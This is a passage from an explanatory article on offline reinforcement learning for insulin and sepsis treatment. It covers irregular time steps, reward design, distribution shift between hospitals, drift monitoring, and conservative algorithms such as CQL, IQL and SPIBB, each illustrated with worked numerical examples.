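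FQE did not reveal the failure. For policies trained on averaged records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those they achieved in the simulator. Its predictions for policies trained on unprocessed records were reasonably accurate. The difference is probably because the evaluation used the same averaged data as the training. If the records falsely show that a dose works well, a second model trained on them will repeat the error. A hospital with only the averaged records could approve such a policy for a trial because it scored well.

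The interpolated records gave accurate predictions, but policies trained on them were worse than those trained on unprocessed data. A policy trained on 10-minute steps learns as if it could correct a dose 10 minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, a rate meant for 10 minutes can do a lot of harm. These policies were disappointing even when they could act every 10 minutes, so Frost and colleagues also suspect that splitting one decision into twelve gives errors more chances to build up.

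### Keeping the real intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend a semi-Markov decision process, which keeps the time between decisions as part of the data. If the next decision comes after Δt time steps, the target for the Q-value becomes

*r* + γ^Δt × V(*s′*)

where V(*s′*) is the estimated value of the next state and *r* is the discounted sum of all the rewards earned while the dose was running. Their time step is 10 minutes and γ is 0.99. The value of the next state therefore counts for 0.99 if the next decision comes after 10 minutes, and for 0.99¹², or 0.89, if it comes after two hours. An ordinary Markov model would use 0.99 in both cases. The longer interval also adds up twelve rewards instead of one, so a dose that is harmless for 10 minutes but dangerous for two hours gets a lower value when it runs for longer.

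Researchers rarely model irregular time intervals explicitly. Seven of the 50 studies in the review did not resample their data, and only one of those seven explicitly modelled the irregular intervals.

The simulated trial is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The programs saw little more than glucose, infusion rate, time of day and recent carbohydrates, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would from a full hospital record. The random intervals were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real nurses return sooner to patients who worry them. All three algorithms learned directly from the records, so methods that first build a model of the patient might be affected differently.

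### Shorter windows and fewer comparable patients

Another option is to keep the windows but shorten them. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They took the state from the window before the treatment, which avoids look-ahead, and used an algorithm that excludes treatments clinicians rarely chose.

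Each policy in the table used one step size for both training and testing. Survival under the clinicians was 94.1%. The last column estimates how many of the roughly 2,750 test stays effectively contributed to the result, since the method relies on patients whose recorded treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

| Time step | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective number of stays |
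|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% (92.6–97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

The estimates come from differently processed data, so Sun and Tang also tested every policy on data with each of the other step sizes. On one-hour data, the one-hour and two-hour policies reached 95.8% and 96.3%, compared with 93.3% for the eight-hour policy. They conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. This support for shorter steps is modest, because the intervals overlap and the pattern changed when they used a neural network to estimate the clinicians' habits.

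The remedies also conflict. Taking the state from the previous window removes look-ahead, but a reading taken before a dose in the same window can then appear to come after it. Shorter windows make this less common, but if the dose follows the reading by 14 minutes, the two would still share a half-hour window about half the time. Half-hour windows also divide a 72-hour record into 144 decisions, compared with 18 for four-hour windows. With more decisions, fewer patients have doses that match the policy throughout, so shorter windows make the data more faithful but the evaluation less reliable.

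Keeping the real intervals avoids this trade-off and is probably the best choice when the records show each decision, but often they don't. Frost and colleagues could mark exactly when the program made a choice in the simulator. An infusion that ran unchanged for two hours in a hospital record could mean that nobody looked at the patient, or that a nurse checked three times and decided not to change it.

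Once-daily insulin is an easier case because the dose has a clear time. But averaging glucose over the calendar day would still mix the fasting reading that prompted the dose with readings taken after it.

### What different rewards teach

The reward can distort learning even if the states and times are correct. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained the same conservative algorithm on intensive-care sepsis records with four rewards.

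| Reward | How it scores a patient's stay |
|---|---|
| Death | Nothing until the end, then a fixed gain for survival or an equal loss for death |
| Organ failure | Penalties for failing organs and rising lactate, plus a score for survival |
| Vital signs | A penalty at every step for abnormal vital signs, plus a score for survival |
| Discharge summaries | Step-by-step scores learned from a language model's grades of how well each stay went |

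The policies differed mainly in how much treatment they recommended. The one based on discharge summaries recommended little treatment for milder cases and moderate fluids for severe ones. Tan and colleagues associate the outcome-based rewards with more aggressive treatment. They give mortality figures for three policies, all of which had a similar link with survival. Patients whose treatment was closer to the discharge-summary policy also spent more days without organ support.

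That last result doesn't show that the discharge-summary policy is better. Healthier patients need less treatment and recover faster, so a policy that recommends low doses will tend to match the care of patients who would have done well anyway. Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, initial organ failure and several other factors, but describe their results as associations. They also found that patients treated differently from this policy received more drugs, which is partly because the policy recommends low doses, so high doses will always differ from it.

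Each reward also has its own flaws. A reward based only on death gives the same score to a patient who recovers and goes home after three days and one who leaves on permanent dialysis. It also arrives once per stay, so the program has to infer which of many doses affected the outcome. Organ-failure scores give more frequent feedback, but the usual one, SOFA, adds points for higher doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, so a reward based on it partly measures the treatment itself.

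Small rewards can also add up to outweigh the outcome that matters. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a system that learned when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Its reward was −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, another blood-pressure drug. Before discounting, 20 reductions would offset the penalty for a death. Since vasopressin often allows doctors to lower norepinephrine, a policy could earn these points by starting vasopressin early, whether or not more patients survived.

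Glucose rewards raise the same problem. The Shanghai system scores any low reading as −1. The formula that Frost and colleagues used in their simulated trial penalises a glucose of 40 (about −19) far more than one of 68 (about −0.7), but it also multiplies positive scores by ten, so a reading of 110 earns about +51. One 10-minute step at 110 and two at 40 therefore total about +13, while three steps at 180 total roughly zero. The formula scores the first pattern higher, although a glucose of 40 is an emergency and 180 is only just high enough to treat.

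## Does a policy learned in one hospital hold in another?

A policy that keeps to doses clinicians often gave can still do harm in a second hospital, or in the first one a few years later. Gazi and colleagues note that in healthcare, both the recorded variables and the relationships between them can change within a few years. They contrast this with the racing game Gran Turismo, where a program trained in simulation beat champion human players. The program's developers could leave it unchanged because the game stays much the same from race to race.

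Distribution shift is a difference between the states and doses in the training records and those that occur when the policy is used. A policy can cause it by choosing unusual doses, but it can also arise when every dose is ordinary. Even when the recorded state is the same, a dose can have a different effect in use than it had in the records.

### Kidney function, steroids and breakfast

The second hospital may treat a different mix of patients. The kidneys clear part of the insulin in the blood, so a dose lasts longer in someone whose kidneys work poorly. Suppose 20 units causes low glucose in 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 15% of patients with poor kidney function. If 10% of patients in the first hospital have poor kidney function, the rate of low glucose there is 3.3%. In a hospital where 40% do, it is 7.2%, although no individual responds differently. A policy whose state includes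 a kidney test can learn a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function, provided the first hospital treated enough of them.

The response to a dose can also change. Steroids such as dexamethasone make the body less sensitive to insulin. Suppose the first hospital rarely gave them for pneumonia and the second gives them routinely. In the earlier Q-learning example, the man with pneumonia got 24 units and woke with a glucose of 150, which produced a target of 4.2. On steroids, the same dose might leave him at 230, with a reward of −0.2 and a next state worth 2.5. The target would then be −0.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.05, but a fixed policy would keep using the old estimate. The danger is greater when the steroids stop, because the insulin dose that suited him the day before may now be far too high.

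Steroids count as a change in patients if the state includes steroid treatment, because someone taking them is then just a less common kind of patient. If the state leaves steroid treatment out, they count as a change in response. The same recorded state now leads to a different result, and more records from the first hospital won't help.

Differences in hospital routine can also lead to wrong doses. Suppose nurses in the first hospital measure glucose before breakfast, while those in the second often measure it after. A patient with a fasting glucose of 105 might then have a reading of 185. The titration table that Wang and colleagues used for comparison leaves the dose unchanged at 105 and adds 6 units at 185. Three such mornings would add 18 units to a dose that was already right, though the extra insulin would probably lower the later readings and slow the increase. A policy trained on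 fasting readings could make the same mistake.

Nurses who measure glucose at 3 a.m. can catch a falling reading and give juice, so records from their ward make a large evening dose of insulin look safer than it would be on a ward where nobody checks until morning.

A change of glucose sensor can also affect how well a policy transfers. Prioleau, Lu and Cui (2025), in *Glucose-ML*, compared ten public diabetes datasets. The Medtronic and Dexcom sensors generally measure glucose every 5 minutes, and the FreeStyle Libre sensors every 15. If glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, consecutive readings differ by 10 mg/dL at 5-minute intervals and by 30 mg/dL at 15-minute intervals. A program that calculates the trend from the last two readings, without accounting for the time between them, would get a rise three times as steep after a switch from a 5-minute sensor to a 15-minute one.

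Prioleau and colleagues also tested a trivial forecast, which assumes that glucose in 30 minutes will equal the current reading. Its root-mean-square error was 16 mg/dL in a dataset of people with prediabetes or no diabetes and 28 mg/dL in one of people with type 1 diabetes. A method can therefore look much more accurate in one place than another just because the patients' glucose is easier to predict there.

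### The cost of unfamiliar virtual patients

In a simulator, researchers can change the patients and keep everything else the same. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits during training. Each policy learned by trial and error on one virtual patient to recommend meals and doses of fast-acting insulin. The researchers then tested it over seven simulated days on patients with different insulin sensitivity and absorption, which the policy could not observe directly.

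Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time, but the new patients' glucose only 74% to 78% of the time. Each of the seven lost about 8 to 13 percentage points. On the training patients, all seven met targets such as at least 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of dangerous glucose values. On the new patients, none met either target on average. The eighth algorithm did poorly on both groups, with less than 40% of time in range.

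Training on a single patient is a harsh test, since thousands of hospital records would expose a policy to far more variety. Still, the limits held only for the patients on whom the algorithms had trained, so calling such a policy "safe" can mislead. *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Kondrup and colleagues, 2026) studies one possible remedy, which uses differences in insulin response to guide what a program carries over to a new virtual patient.

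### A sepsis policy from Boston to Amsterdam

Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to move a sepsis treatment policy between real hospitals. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, they trained a policy for fluids and blood-pressure drugs on MIMIC records from Boston and applied it to intensive-care records from Amsterdam. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a different policy would have performed. By this estimate, the policy did better than the doctors in both places, even though the patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two.

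If evaluations of a policy at two hospitals agree, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one of them, such as a local coding habit. Agreement is much weaker evidence against a bias they share. For example, confounding by how sick the patients looked could distort both evaluations in the same way.

The systematic review *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill patients?* (2024) found that every study it covered reported a policy that did better than clinicians in retrospective evaluation, but none had shown better outcomes for patients. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), warns that the results of such evaluations may not hold in other settings or as practice changes. Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department would probably be harder than moving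 it between American and European intensive care units, because newly arrived patients have few laboratory results and little recorded history from the preceding hours.

### The 98% figure from Ohio and Shanghai

Mi and colleagues made a much stronger claim in 2026. They used implicit Q-learning to train policies on three glucose datasets, one from Ohio and two from Shanghai, and reported that the policies kept over 98% of their performance when moved from one dataset to another. They suggested that the method had captured "fundamental glucose-insulin dynamics".

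A policy learned in one hospital probably won't hold in another, because the patients are so different. *OhioT1DM Dataset* describes 12 people with type 1 diabetes, all on insulin pumps, with eight weeks of data each. *Chinese diabetes datasets for data-driven machine learning* (2023) describes two datasets from Shanghai. In one, 10 of the 12 people had a slowly developing form of type 1 diabetes that begins in adulthood. The other covers 100 people with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin but respond to it less.

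Mi and colleagues worked from past records, so nobody received the policy's doses and the time in range they report can't have been measured under those doses. It must come either from a model that predicts glucose under new doses or from the readings patients logged while taking their own doses, but it is unclear from the abstract which. Prioleau and colleagues report the logged time in range for the same datasets, and the two sets of figures are close.

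| Dataset | Reported for the policy | Logged by the patients | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, type 1 | 68.5% | 63.2% | +5.3 |
| Shanghai, type 1 | 54.3% | 53.4% | +0.9 |
| Shanghai, type 2 | 78.9% | 79.2% | −0.3 |

Prioleau and colleagues left out days with too few readings and averaged over the rest, so a different choice of days could explain some or all of the Ohio gap. The match suggests that the policy's figures largely mirror what patients were already doing, but doesn't prove it, since a model fitted to the same records could also produce similar averages.

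If the figures come from logged readings, retention near 100% is guaranteed, because a policy trained in Ohio doesn't change any readings from Shanghai. A policy that gave no insulin would retain its performance just as well. If a model produced the figures, the result is only as reliable as the model's predictions for doses that the patients didn't take. Either way, the 98% is weak evidence that a policy from Ohio would dose people in Shanghai safely.

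### When the policy writes its own records

A hospital can retrain its policy on new records to keep up with changes. Gazi and colleagues describe a repeated cycle of deploying a system, analysing the results and deploying a revised version. But once clinicians follow a policy, it also affects the records used to train the next version.

Suppose doctors used to give similar patients 20, 24 or 28 units about equally often. The policy recommends 28, and the doctors now follow it 95% of the time. The new records will contain many outcomes at 28 units, which will help correct the policy if it overrated that dose. But they will include too few patients on 24 units to show whether the policy underrated that one.

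Suppose low glucose occurs in 8% of patients on 28 units of insulin and 5% of those on 24. If half the patients were randomly assigned to each dose, a study would need about 2,100 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one patient in 20 received 24 units, the study would need about 9,000.

In practice, doctors don't depart from the policy at random. On the invented ward where 40 of the 100 patients aren't eating, 20 units for everyone would cause low glucose in 13.2%. Suppose the policy recommends that dose, but the doctors notice 30 of the 40 and cut their dose to 8 units, so 70 patients get 20 units. Their expected rate of low glucose is

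(60 × 2% + 10 × 30%) / 70 = 6%

If the doctors notice all 40, the rate falls to 2%. Each correction makes the policy's mistake harder to see in the outcomes, so a program that retrains on these records will again treat 20 units as safe for everyone.

Once a policy is in use, the recorded doses are largely its own and vary less. Methods that keep a policy close to past doses can make this worse. Records from before the policy was used contain more variety, but they describe older practice.

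As a simple precaution, a hospital can record the suggested dose next to the dose given, with the doctor's reason for any change. On the invented ward, the 30 reductions would then be visible in the records even if no patient had low glucose. A hospital could also choose at random between doses that doctors consider equally reasonable, such as 24 and 28 units. This would preserve some variety in the doses and keep the doctors' reasons for choosing a dose from affecting the comparison, but no ward would include 40 units among the options.

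### Detecting drift

Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time. The quickest check compares new patients with those in the training records, for instance by age, kidney tests and usual doses. It would catch a rise in kidney disease within weeks, but it would miss a change in steroid use, which the state doesn't include. It would also miss a change in whether glucose is measured before or after breakfast, because a reading of 185 mg/dL is recorded the same way in both cases.

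Prediction errors can reveal some of these hidden changes. A system like RL-DITR, which already predicts the next glucose reading, could compare each prediction with the actual reading. Suppose the errors for individual patients have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the daily average over 25 patients has a standard deviation of 6 mg/dL. If steroids then pushed readings an average of 9 mg/dL above the predictions, the shift would be 1.5 standard deviations of the daily average.

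A cumulative sum chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control, adds up such small deviations:

S ← max(0, S + x − 0.5)

Here x is the day's average error in standard deviations, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes 4. With a shift of 1.5, S grows by about 1 a day, so the alarm comes after about five days on average. With no shift, the chart would raise about one false alarm a year. The calculation assumes the daily averages are independent, which is optimistic when many of the same patients are still on the ward the next morning.

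An alarm shows only that the predictions no longer fit the data. The cause could be steroids, a new sensor or a change in meal times, and someone has to find out which.

Outcomes are more directly relevant, but they take longer to measure and vary more by chance. If the rate of low glucose doubles from 3% to 6% on a ward with 100 patients a month, the hospital should expect six cases a month instead of three. But at the old rate, six or more would still occur by chance in about 8% of months. If a sepsis policy is judged by deaths within 90 days, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients a month would treat about 300 more before it had complete results for the first month.

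Clinicians also prevent many of the outcomes that would show a policy is dosing badly. If a nurse finds a glucose of 75 and falling and gives juice, no low reading enters the record. Counting these rescues and the doses that doctors changed reveals some of the problems that the outcomes miss. But doctors may change fewer doses because the policy has improved or because they have stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital could take a random sample of accepted doses and ask a doctor who hasn't seen the suggestions what they would have given.

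## How do conservative methods keep doses close to past practice?

Clinicians catch only some of a policy's bad doses, so a hospital wants a policy that suggests few of them. Conservative methods try to produce one by avoiding doses with little support in the records or assigning them lower estimated values, though the methods differ in what they restrict.

| What the method restricts | Main methods |
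|---|---|
| Which doses the policy can choose | Batch-constrained Q-learning; TD3 with behaviour cloning |
| The Q-values of unusual doses | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) |
| Which doses the program evaluates in training | Implicit Q-learning (IQL) |
| Rewards where a model of the patient is uncertain | MOPO |
| Changes from past practice where data are thin | Safe policy improvement (SPIBB) |

Suppose 100 past patients had the same recorded state. Eighty received dose A and had an average return of 6, 15 received B and averaged 7, and 5 received C and averaged 9. Ordinary Q-learning would give C to every patient in that state. But if individual returns have a standard deviation of 4, the average for C has a standard error of 1.8, so its 3-point lead over A could well be due to chance.

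### Limiting the choice of dose

Batch-constrained Q-learning is the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for extrapolation error. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* gives a simple version for a fixed list of doses. A model first learns how often clinicians gave each dose in each state. The policy then picks the dose with the highest Q-value among those that satisfy

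G(*a*|*s*) / max G(*â*|*s*) > c

Here G(*a*|*s*) is the estimated share of patients in state *s* who received dose *a*, the maximum is the share of the most common dose, and c is a cut-off between 0 and 1. In the example, the ratio is 1 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.06 for C. A cut-off of 0.3 leaves only A. At a cut-off of 0.1, the policy chooses B, and at 0.05 it chooses C. A cut-off of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a value close to 1 gives imitation.

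The Q-learning update applies the same filter. It takes the maximum over only the permitted next doses, so a falsely high value for 40 units can't inflate the value of the dose before it.

Sun and Tang used this method in their sepsis study, but they set a minimum for each treatment's share instead of its ratio to the most common treatment's share. A minimum ratio is stricter where clinicians mostly agree. For example, a treatment with a 5% share has a ratio of 0.06 if the most common treatment has an 80% share, but 0.25 if the most common has only 20%.

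In the Atari experiments where standard methods did worse than the policy that produced the data, batch-constrained Q-learning matched or beat a version of that policy without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues liken this result to robust imitation. They also prove that their method does at least as well as past practice from any recorded state. The proof requires that the number of states is finite and that each dose always has the same effect in the same state, but the second condition doesn't hold for patients.

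TD3 is a standard algorithm for choices on a continuous scale, such as any dose from 1 to 40 units. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted it to fixed records by adding one behaviour-cloning term, and matched the best methods of the time. As *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) writes it, the policy maximises the average over the records of

Q(*s*, π(*s*)) − α × (π(*s*) − *a*)²

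where π(*s*) is the policy's dose and *a* is the recorded one. The first term favours doses with high Q-values, the second penalises distance from the recorded dose, and α (alpha) sets the balance. Suppose the recorded dose is 24 units and the Q-value rises by 0.1 with each extra unit. The best compromise is 24 + 0.1/(2α), which is 28 units at α = 0.0125 and 25 units at α = 0.05.

This penalty can pull the policy towards a dose that nobody gave. On the invented ward where 60 patients received 20 units and 40 received 8, the dose with the smallest average penalty is 15.2 units. Batch-constrained Q-learning would have to choose either 20 or 8 units.

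### Lowering the values of unusual doses

Conservative Q-learning leaves every dose available but lowers the Q-values of unusual ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-values to minimise

α × (average Q under μ − average Q under β) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves each Q-value towards its target. In the first term, β (beta) is the share of patients who received each dose in the records, and μ (mu) is a second set of shares, chosen by the designer for comparison. Minimising this term lowers the Q-values of doses that are more common in μ than in the records and raises the Q-values of doses that clinicians gave more often. α controls how strong this effect is.

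For a single decision with a separate Q-value for each dose, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target − α × (μ/β − 1)

If μ is uniform, each of the three doses has a share of one third. The penalty for C at α = 1 is then 0.333/0.05 − 1, or 5.67.

| Dose | Logged share | Raw value | μ/β − 1 | Value at α = 1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6 | −0.58 | **6.6** | 6.3 | 6.1 |
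| B | 15% | 7 | 1.22 | 5.8 | **6.4** | 6.8 |
| C | 5% | 9 | 5.67 | 3.3 | 6.2 | **7.9** |

A wins when α is above about 0.55, C wins when it is below 0.45, and B wins in between.

Kumar and colleagues usually let μ follow the current Q-values, so that the doses with the highest estimates are pushed down most. This makes sense because overestimated doses do the most damage. The same doces come out highest as before, with the three values settling at about 6.4, 6.0 and 5.6 when α = 1, and at about 6.2, 6.8 and 7.2 when α = 0.2.

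The penalty depends on how common a dose is, while the uncertainty depends on how many patients received it. If the hospital had 100,000 such patients instead of 100, then 5,000 would have received C and its average would be very reliable, but at a fixed α the penalty would still be 5.67. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed in their theory shrinks as the data grow, but someone has to lower it manually.

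A penalty also doesn't rule out a dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with CQL may still assign high values to poorly supported treatments, so it describes a "guarded" version.

### What the lower bound promises

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is no higher than the true value, so a hospital could treat the estimate as a lower bound. In three simulated robot tasks, CQL's estimates stayed below the actual returns, while the other methods they tested tended to overestimate them.

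The guarantee covers a policy's average value and requires μ to match that policy. With the uniform μ in the example, A's value rose from 6 to 6.6, so the result isn't a lower bound. If μ always chooses A, as the policy does, the value becomes 6 − (1/0.8 − 1), or 5.75. For a policy that always chooses C, the same calculation gives 9 − 19 = −10. This is a valid lower bound if C's true value is 9, but it's useless for deciding whether to give C.

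The proof also requires that clinicians gave every dose at least occasionally in every recorded state, and that α is large enough to outweigh chance errors. How large α must be depends on how variable the outcomes are. The basic proof assumes a separate Q-value for every state and dose, though Kumar and colleagues extend it to some neural networks. For the full algorithm, the policy must also change slowly during training.

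Confounding also breaks the guarantee, because the theorem's α accounts only for chance errors. On the invented ward, where 60% of patients received 20 units, the penalty for giving that dose to everyone is only α × (1/0.6 − 1), or 0.67α.

A second theorem compares the learned policy with past practice. With high probability, the policy's return is at least the clinicians' return minus an allowance, ζ. The allowance grows with sampling error and shrinks as the policy's estimated improvement increases. Part of the sampling error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The theorem could therefore allow a large loss when treatment is long and there are few patients. Both theorems concern average reward, so a policy could satisfy both and still cause severe low glucose in a few patients.

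### Learning only from logged doses

CQL evaluates doses that nobody gave so that it can penalise them. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating them during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Q-learning update with V(*s*), an estimate of how well the better logged doses do in a state. They train it to minimise the average of

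w × (Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))²

over the recorded doses. The weight w is τ (tau) when the dose's Q-value is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, both sides count equally and V is the ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to the better doses and pulls V upwards. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

| τ | V for doses A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.30 |
| 0.7 | 6.55 |
| 0.9 | 7.07 |
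| 0.99 | 8.54 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches 9, the highest value among the logged doses. The calculation does not use a dose of 40 units, which nobody received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a program can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported choices.

The method fits the Q-values to the ordinary average of the target, *r* + γV(*s′*). Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two steps separate to limit the effect of luck. If they took an upper expectile of the outcomes directly, a patient who happened to do well on a bad dose would make that dose look good.

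Finally, the program learns a policy by copying the recorded doses, weighting each one by exp(k × (Q − V)). At k = 0 this is plain imitation, which gives A, B and C to 80%, 15% and 5% of patients. At k = 0.5 the shares are 63%, 19% and 18%, and at k = 3 almost everyone gets C.

IQL uses C's average of 9 without adjusting for the fact that it comes from only five patients. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed choices and guarding against noise in small samples. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut IQL's total score by 16.2% in its tests.

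### Geometric pessimism on sepsis records

Wanjari's 2026 sepsis study tried to correct this weakness by adding a penalty for isolated records to IQL. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are the patient's state and the treatment. The program measures the average distance from each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30% of records with the closest neighbours get no penalty. For the rest, it converts the extra distance into a score U and subtracts from the reward

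λ × (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) × U

where λ (lambda) sets the overall strength. A score of 1 costs 1.25λ and a score of 3 costs about 4.9λ, so the penalty grows faster than the distance. The program computes all the penalties once before training, so the method runs about as fast as IQL.

Wanjari first tested it on three simulated robots, with five training runs for each. On Hopper, the method's average score was 98.9, compared with 80.1 for IQL and 82.6 for CQL. IQL's scores varied so much between runs that the gain of 18.9 over IQL has a standard error of about 10. On the other two robots, the methods did about equally well.

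The sepsis test compared IQL with and without the penalty.

| Measure | IQL | With geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Q-value of policy's choice minus clinicians' | −0.017 | +0.014 |

No patient received the policy's doses, and the study does not estimate survival. Wanjari interprets the positive Q-value difference as active improvement, but the geometric policy's Q-values come from rewards that already include the penalty. The policy could therefore score higher by choosing more familiar treatments without helping patients. Agreement in the last steps is also ambiguous because it includes patients who died as well as those who recovered.

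Wanjari proves that a distance penalty can keep Q-values below their true values if those values change smoothly with state and dose. However, the proof doesn't cover the algorithm that produced the sepsis results. The proof uses a penalty that is zero for every recorded combination of state and treatment, but the algorithm penalises up to 70% of the records and never calculates a penalty for an unrecorded treatment.

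### Penalising uncertain predictions

A program can also learn a model of how patients respond and train its policy on that model, as the Shanghai insulin system does. The danger is that the policy will find doses for which the model's predictions are wrong but attractive. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ × *u*(*s*, *a*)

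Here *r* is the predicted reward, *u* is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. To measure *u*, the method trains several models on the same records. Each model predicts the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and *u* is the largest of these standard deviations.

Suppose the models predict a reward of 0.6 for 24 units and 0.8 for 40. Their largest standard deviation for next-day glucose is 12 mg/dL at 24 units and 45 mg/dL at 40. Subtracting λ = 0.01 times these standard deviations lowers the rewards to 0.48 and 0.35, so 24 units now has the higher reward.

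*MOPO* proves that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low, provided *u* is an upper bound on the model's error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that practical versions estimate this bound with rules of thumb. Models trained on the same incomplete records can all make wrong predictions with high confidence.

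*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance, even when the records contain expert decisions.

### Falling back on past practice

Safe policy improvement changes past practice only where the records contain enough examples. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which sets a minimum number of examples, N. If fewer than N patients in a state received a dose, the policy keeps giving that dose as often as clinicians did. Other patients in that state get the best of the doses that at least N patients received.

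With N = 10, dose C keeps its 5% share because only five patients received it. The other 95% of patients get B, which has the higher average of the other two doses. With N = 20, B and C keep their old shares, so nothing changes. If the hospital had 1,000 patients in the same proportions, 50 would have received C, and with N = 10 the policy could give it to everyone. SPIBB therefore uses the extra data automatically, whereas CQL needs a lower α. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used N = 10 in its experiments as the best compromise.

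The 2017 paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. This makes SPIBB attractive for medicine, but keeping C's share at 5% means giving C to a random 5% of patients with the same recorded state. Clinicians may have chosen the five patients who originally received C for a reason nobody recorded. A variant of SPIBB removes rare doses that look worse than the alternatives, but C would remain because it looks better.

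### Choosing how cautious to be

| Method and setting | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained, c = 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 | A | B | C |
| CQL, α = 1, 0.5, 0.2 | A | B | C |
| SPIBB, N = 20, 10, 5 | Past mix | 95% B, 5% C | C |
| IQL, k = 0, 0.5, 3 | Past mix | 63% A | Nearly all C |

All of these policies come from the same 100 patients. In a simulator, researchers can try each setting and keep the best. For ordinary prediction, they can hold back some records and see which setting predicts them most accurately. Holding back records works less well for dosing, because the record of a patient who received A doesn't show how that patient would have done on C.

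*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that healthcare researchers must use off-policy evaluation to choose an algorithm's settings, and that this evaluation has errors and settings of its own. Most earlier studies had fixed their settings in advance. The choice of settings matters because the experiments in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) showed that the algorithms' results vary with it.

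More records can reduce the doubt. If another five patients on C averaged only 5, its early lead was probably luck. But some doubt would remain, and the records can't determine how much possible benefit is worth giving up to avoid a possible harm. Clinicians should make that choice, and a study should report which doses its policy would recommend at several levels of caution. A very cautious setting may also slow the policy's improvement if it later learns from new patients.

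### Rare doses and dangerous doses

Conservative methods discourage doses that are rare in patient records. Rarity is often a warning sign, since doctors avoid giving 40 units to a patient who needs 20 because they expect it to cause harm. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) cites earlier work in which learned sepsis policies often recommended high doses of blood-pressure drugs where clinicians usually gave none. Penalizing rare treatments made the paper's own policies less aggressive.

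But a dose that is rare overall may be right for a small group of patients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients take steroids, and 8 of those 10 are the only patients who need and receive 40 units of insulin. If the program treats steroid patients as a separate group, the share of patients who received that dose is 80%, and CQL favours it. If the program groups all patients together, the share is 0.8%. With three dose levels and α = 1, the penalty is then about 41, and the steroid patients will get too little insulin.

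Removing rare treatments from the records before training has the same drawback. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, warns that this filtering can discard valuable interventions. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* adds that "rare" has no clear cut-off and that some rare treatments may be crucial for finding a better policy.

Common doses can be wrong. If most doctors on a ward forget to reduce insulin when a patient stops eating, the full dose is the common one. CQL would raise its value purely because it is common, as it raised A from 6 to 6.6. With enough outcome data, the low glucose readings may outweigh that increase, but with a strict setting CQL still favors the full dose.

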